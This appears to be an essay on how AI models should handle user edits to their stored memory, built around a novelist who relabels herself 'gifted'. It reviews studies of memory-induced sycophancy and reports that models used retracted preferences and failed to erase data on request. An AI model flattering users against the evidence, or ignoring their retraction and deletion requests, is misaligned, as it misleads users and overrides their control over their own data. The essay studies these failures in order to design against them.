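But people don't always want flattery. According to William Swann's self-verification theory, they also want others to see them as they see themselves, even when their self-image is poor. In an experiment Swann and others published in 1987, people with a low opinion of their own social skills felt better after favourable feedback but considered unfavourable feedback more accurate. A writer with low confidence might therefore change "promising novelist" to "mediocre novelist", and the assistant would have as little reason to believe her as if she had made a flattering edit.

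How well people know themselves also depends on the trait. Simine Vazire's 2010 study compared self-ratings with ratings by friends and strangers, partly by checking them against behaviour in the laboratory. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and similar traits, which others can't easily see. Friends were better judges of traits such as intelligence, where people have more reason to flatter themselves. Talent for fiction probably belongs with intelligence, so "gifted" is among the least reliable things Dana could write about herself, while her preferences are among the most reliable.

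The assistant's view of the user isn't neutral either. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026) had a model rate 20 office workers' communication styles on 92 items, based on their meeting transcripts and chats, and asked the workers to rate themselves on the same items. On a five-point scale, the model rated the workers 1.69 points higher on preciseness than they rated themselves, and 0.4 points lower on verbal aggressiveness. Part of the reason is that people edit what they write at work.

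The participants then reviewed the model's ratings beside their own, with the quotations behind them. In 411 such reviews, they rejected the model's rating 142 times and adopted it or chose one in between 73 times (about 18%). Several decided they had been too hard on themselves. Others accepted the evidence but still wanted a different description, because they preferred an agent that presented only their work self.

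Shang and colleagues also had a model write replies in each person's style. Participants ranked the version based on their self-ratings first in 25% of scenarios, compared with 32.5% for a generic version and 42.5% for the version based on the inferred profile. The difference between the self-rated and generic versions was not statistically significant. The inferred-profile version also contained excerpts from the person's real messages, which may explain its higher ranking more than the ratings do.

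### What people do with the controls they have

Nobody seems to have measured which entries people change in an assistant's memory, whether their edits make the memory more flattering, or whether the assistant's answers get better or worse afterwards. The existing research is mostly interviews and small studies of awareness.

*Ghost of the past* (2024) found that 35 of 40 participants had never opened the memory panel. After learning about the privacy risks, three deleted everything and two chose to keep everything. In interviews for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), some users of AI companions said they removed conversations to shape what the AI "knew" about them, but the interviews can't show how common this curation is.

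The motives people give are mostly practical. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026), a qualitative study of people who customise social AI, found that 83% of participants wanted clearer and more relevant help with less effort. Dana could easily have wanted the same. If her assistant kept explaining what a first-person narrator is, deleting "beginning" was a sensible way to stop it, and "gifted" may have been an afterthought.

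### Storing whose claim it is

*Memory Sandbox* (Huang and Kamana, 2023), which predates most products with editable memory, lets users view, change and share a chatbot's memories as separate objects. But a memory stored as a plain line of text, such as "gifted novelist", doesn't show whether the claim came from Dana, the assistant or a literary agent.

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives each entry four fields: a claim, the evidence for it, the scope in which it applies, and a status. The status can be active, superseded (a newer preference has replaced it) or retracted (the user has asked the assistant to stop using it). These distinctions matter because a correction changes what the assistant believes happened, a new preference changes what it believes the user wants now, and a request to stop using an entry limits its use without making it false.

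In this format, Dana's entries might look like this after her edit:

| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is writing her first novel | Dana, in conversation, January | Always | Active |
| Is a beginning novelist | The assistant's inference from two questions, January | Explanations of craft | Retracted in June |
| Describes herself as a gifted novelist | Dana's edit, June | How to address her, not how to judge her work | Active |
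| Wants encouraging notes | Dana, in conversation, May | Her own fiction | Active |

She gets her wording, the assistant stops treating her as a beginner, and the fact that this is her first novel survives the edit.

The evidence that models respect such fields is mixed. Lu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write the records and gave them to two larger models, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which answered the questions. On 5,000 questions about users' preferences, the full format raised accuracy by only 1.3 and 1.9 points compared with plain bullet points. They also wrote small sets of ten questions to test particular fields:

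| Situation | Qwen3.5, correct of 10 | DeepSeek, correct of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The preference is active | 10 | 10 |
| A newer preference has replaced it | 9 | 9 |
| It applies only with a partner, and the user is alone | 10 | 2 |
| The user has asked the assistant to stop using it | 1 | 2 |

The records were correct in all ten cases in the last row, but the models mostly used the retracted preference anyway. Dana's third entry contains the same kind of restriction, "not how to judge her work", so I would not rely on a model to follow it.

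Software could enforce the restriction by leaving the entry out of the prompt. Lu and colleagues give a reason for keeping retracted entries visible. In one test, the model had to choose among four answers, and it needed to know that the user had withdrawn a preference for modernist architecture in order to reject the three that mentioned it. This need comes partly from the multiple-choice format, because an assistant that writes its own answer can't easily bring up a preference it never sees. A user who withdrew the entry for privacy would also be unhappy to find it still there with a label.

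HabitusMem also rewrites its records from the raw conversations whenever the history or the request changes. If Dana edited a record directly, the next rewrite would discard her change. A consumer version would have to save her change as a new event in the history, which would also preserve the date of the edit.

### Keeping self-descriptions apart from evidence

*EvoMemState* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates what is true of the user from what is true of the world. It instructs the model that builds the memory to keep evidence that contradicts the user, and never to choose which evidence to keep based on her preferences. Each entry has a type, such as preference, belief or fact. A new entry can supersede only an older one of the same type, and the older one stays in the record.

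That rule suits Dana's edit well. "I am a gifted novelist" is a belief, so it could replace an earlier belief, such as "I'm not much of a writer", but not the fact that two readers lost track of the plot in chapter six. In one of the paper's examples, a user leans towards a product called Atlas, but the assistant recommends its rival Cygnus, which a procurement assessment in the record favours.

EvoMemState raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MemSyco-Bench to 57.6%, from 45.4% with the best existing memory system. MemSyco-Bench tests for sycophancy caused by memory, and many of the same researchers built it. On questions where a memory could mislead the model, it still followed the memory 38% of the time, compared with 47.8% with the next-best system.

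The improvement may not come from separating user and world. Xiang and colleagues did not test EvoMemState without the instruction to keep the two kinds of truth apart. The system also links related entries and uses a second trained model to explain how each memory relates to the question. Removing the links lowered accuracy to 48.7%, and removing the explanations lowered it to 49.6%.

There is also a practical limit, because the user's record often contains no evidence on the point. If only the assistant has read Dana's chapters, "gifted" can be checked only against the text itself.

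### Tone as a setting, and what developers say about praise

If Dana wrote "gifted" because she wanted kinder notes, a style setting would give her those without adding a claim about her ability to the record. When she saves the change, the software could ask whether she wants a different tone, fewer basic explanations, or just a different description. The first two are preferences, and she is the authority on both.

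Even a style setting can reduce accuracy, because asking for warmth can itself increase errors. In a more cautious design, the assistant would first judge the chapter without seeing Dana's profile or style settings, and list the problems and their severity. It would then write to her in the tone she chose, and a check would confirm that the reply includes every serious problem. This requires at least one more model call. I know of no test of this design on fiction, but it follows from the finding that models are much less sycophantic when they have no information about the user.

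The developers' published rules also call for honest feedback. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, said in its 2025 versions that an assistant asked for a critique should be a firm sounding board and not "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI revises the document often, so the wording may have changed since. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and rules out even white lies. This standard applies to sincere statements, so Claude could write a glowing blurb for Dana's back cover if she asked for one, but should not offer the same praise as its opinion of the book.

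A user can ask the assistant to write praise as a writing task or to be gentle, but she can't require its own assessment to be favourable. These rules cover the assistant's answers but don't settle how it should interpret a flattering line in a profile, which Dana may have meant as a request, as information or as neither.

### Showing the effects before saving, and undoing them later

A preview would let Dana see what her edit does before she commits to it. *Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest working example, an industrial system called RAID for engineers who correct descriptions of semiconductor tests. When an engineer changes one description, RAID infers what the engineer meant, proposes a change to the underlying definition, searches for other entries that use it and drafts new versions.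 The engineer approves each step before the next one starts.

RAID found every entry that needed to change in 240 simulated corrections to a public database of drug names. For six of the corrections, it also selected a total of 139 entries that didn't need to change, because one drug's name was part of another's, as "tretinoin" is part of "isotretinoin". A person reviewing the list could catch such mistakes. But the four engineers who tried the system on their own data worried about how far a change would reach, and a list with a count of the affected entries didn't reassure them. They also found it slow to review proposals one at a time.

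For Dana's move, a preview could list her time zone, commute and dentist as entries that depend on it. No other entry depends on "gifted", so it would be more useful to show her two replies to her latest chapter, one written with the old description and one with the new. If the second reply no longer mentions the plot hole, she can see that the edit could lose her useful criticism, though one pair of replies can't show how often that would happen.

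Edits to stored text should be easy to undo. A participant in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) asked for a way to block certain memories and reactivate them later, since people's feelings about the past change. The record could offer a "stop using this" control, which hides an entry from the model but keeps it for the user, and a "delete" control, which removes it permanently after perhaps 30 days. The delay gives users time to reverse a deletion made in a bad mood, but someone deleting an entry for her own safety needs to be able to skip the delay.

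Both controls should be buttons, because memory systems often fail to carry out requests made in conversation. In *HEAMS* (2026), another test of these systems, the best system carried out 47% of requests to erase something, and three of the five that retained information carried out none.

Restoring a line in a profile doesn't undo what the assistant inferred while the edit was in place. If the assistant wrote "ready to approach agents" during the weeks when Dana's profile said "gifted", that entry needs to be reviewed when she changes the description back. Dating each entry lets the software list everything it inferred in between.

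### A review short enough to finish

Most of these controls depend on the user noticing a problem. *What should AI forget?* (2026) observes that users often don't know everything an assistant remembers, and that current controls make them correct memories one at a time. If hardly anyone opens the memory panel, the assistant has to show users the entries unprompted.

The review has to be brief, because a consumer product can't rely on paid two-hour sessions like those in the communication-style study, whose participants received $100. But if a typical record has about 32 entries and three are doubtful, asking the user each month about the five with the weakest support would find most of the errors quickly, provided that the software could identify those five. The review should start with entries that the assistant inferred and those where a mistake could do harm. It should show each entry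 with the sentence that led to it, since seeing the evidence prompted people in that study to reconsider.

During the review, the assistant might tell Dana, "In January I noted that you were a beginning novelist, because you asked what a literary agent does. Should I keep that?" She could answer that she has written short stories for ten years and never needed an agent. That would correct the record better than "gifted" did and give the assistant useful information.
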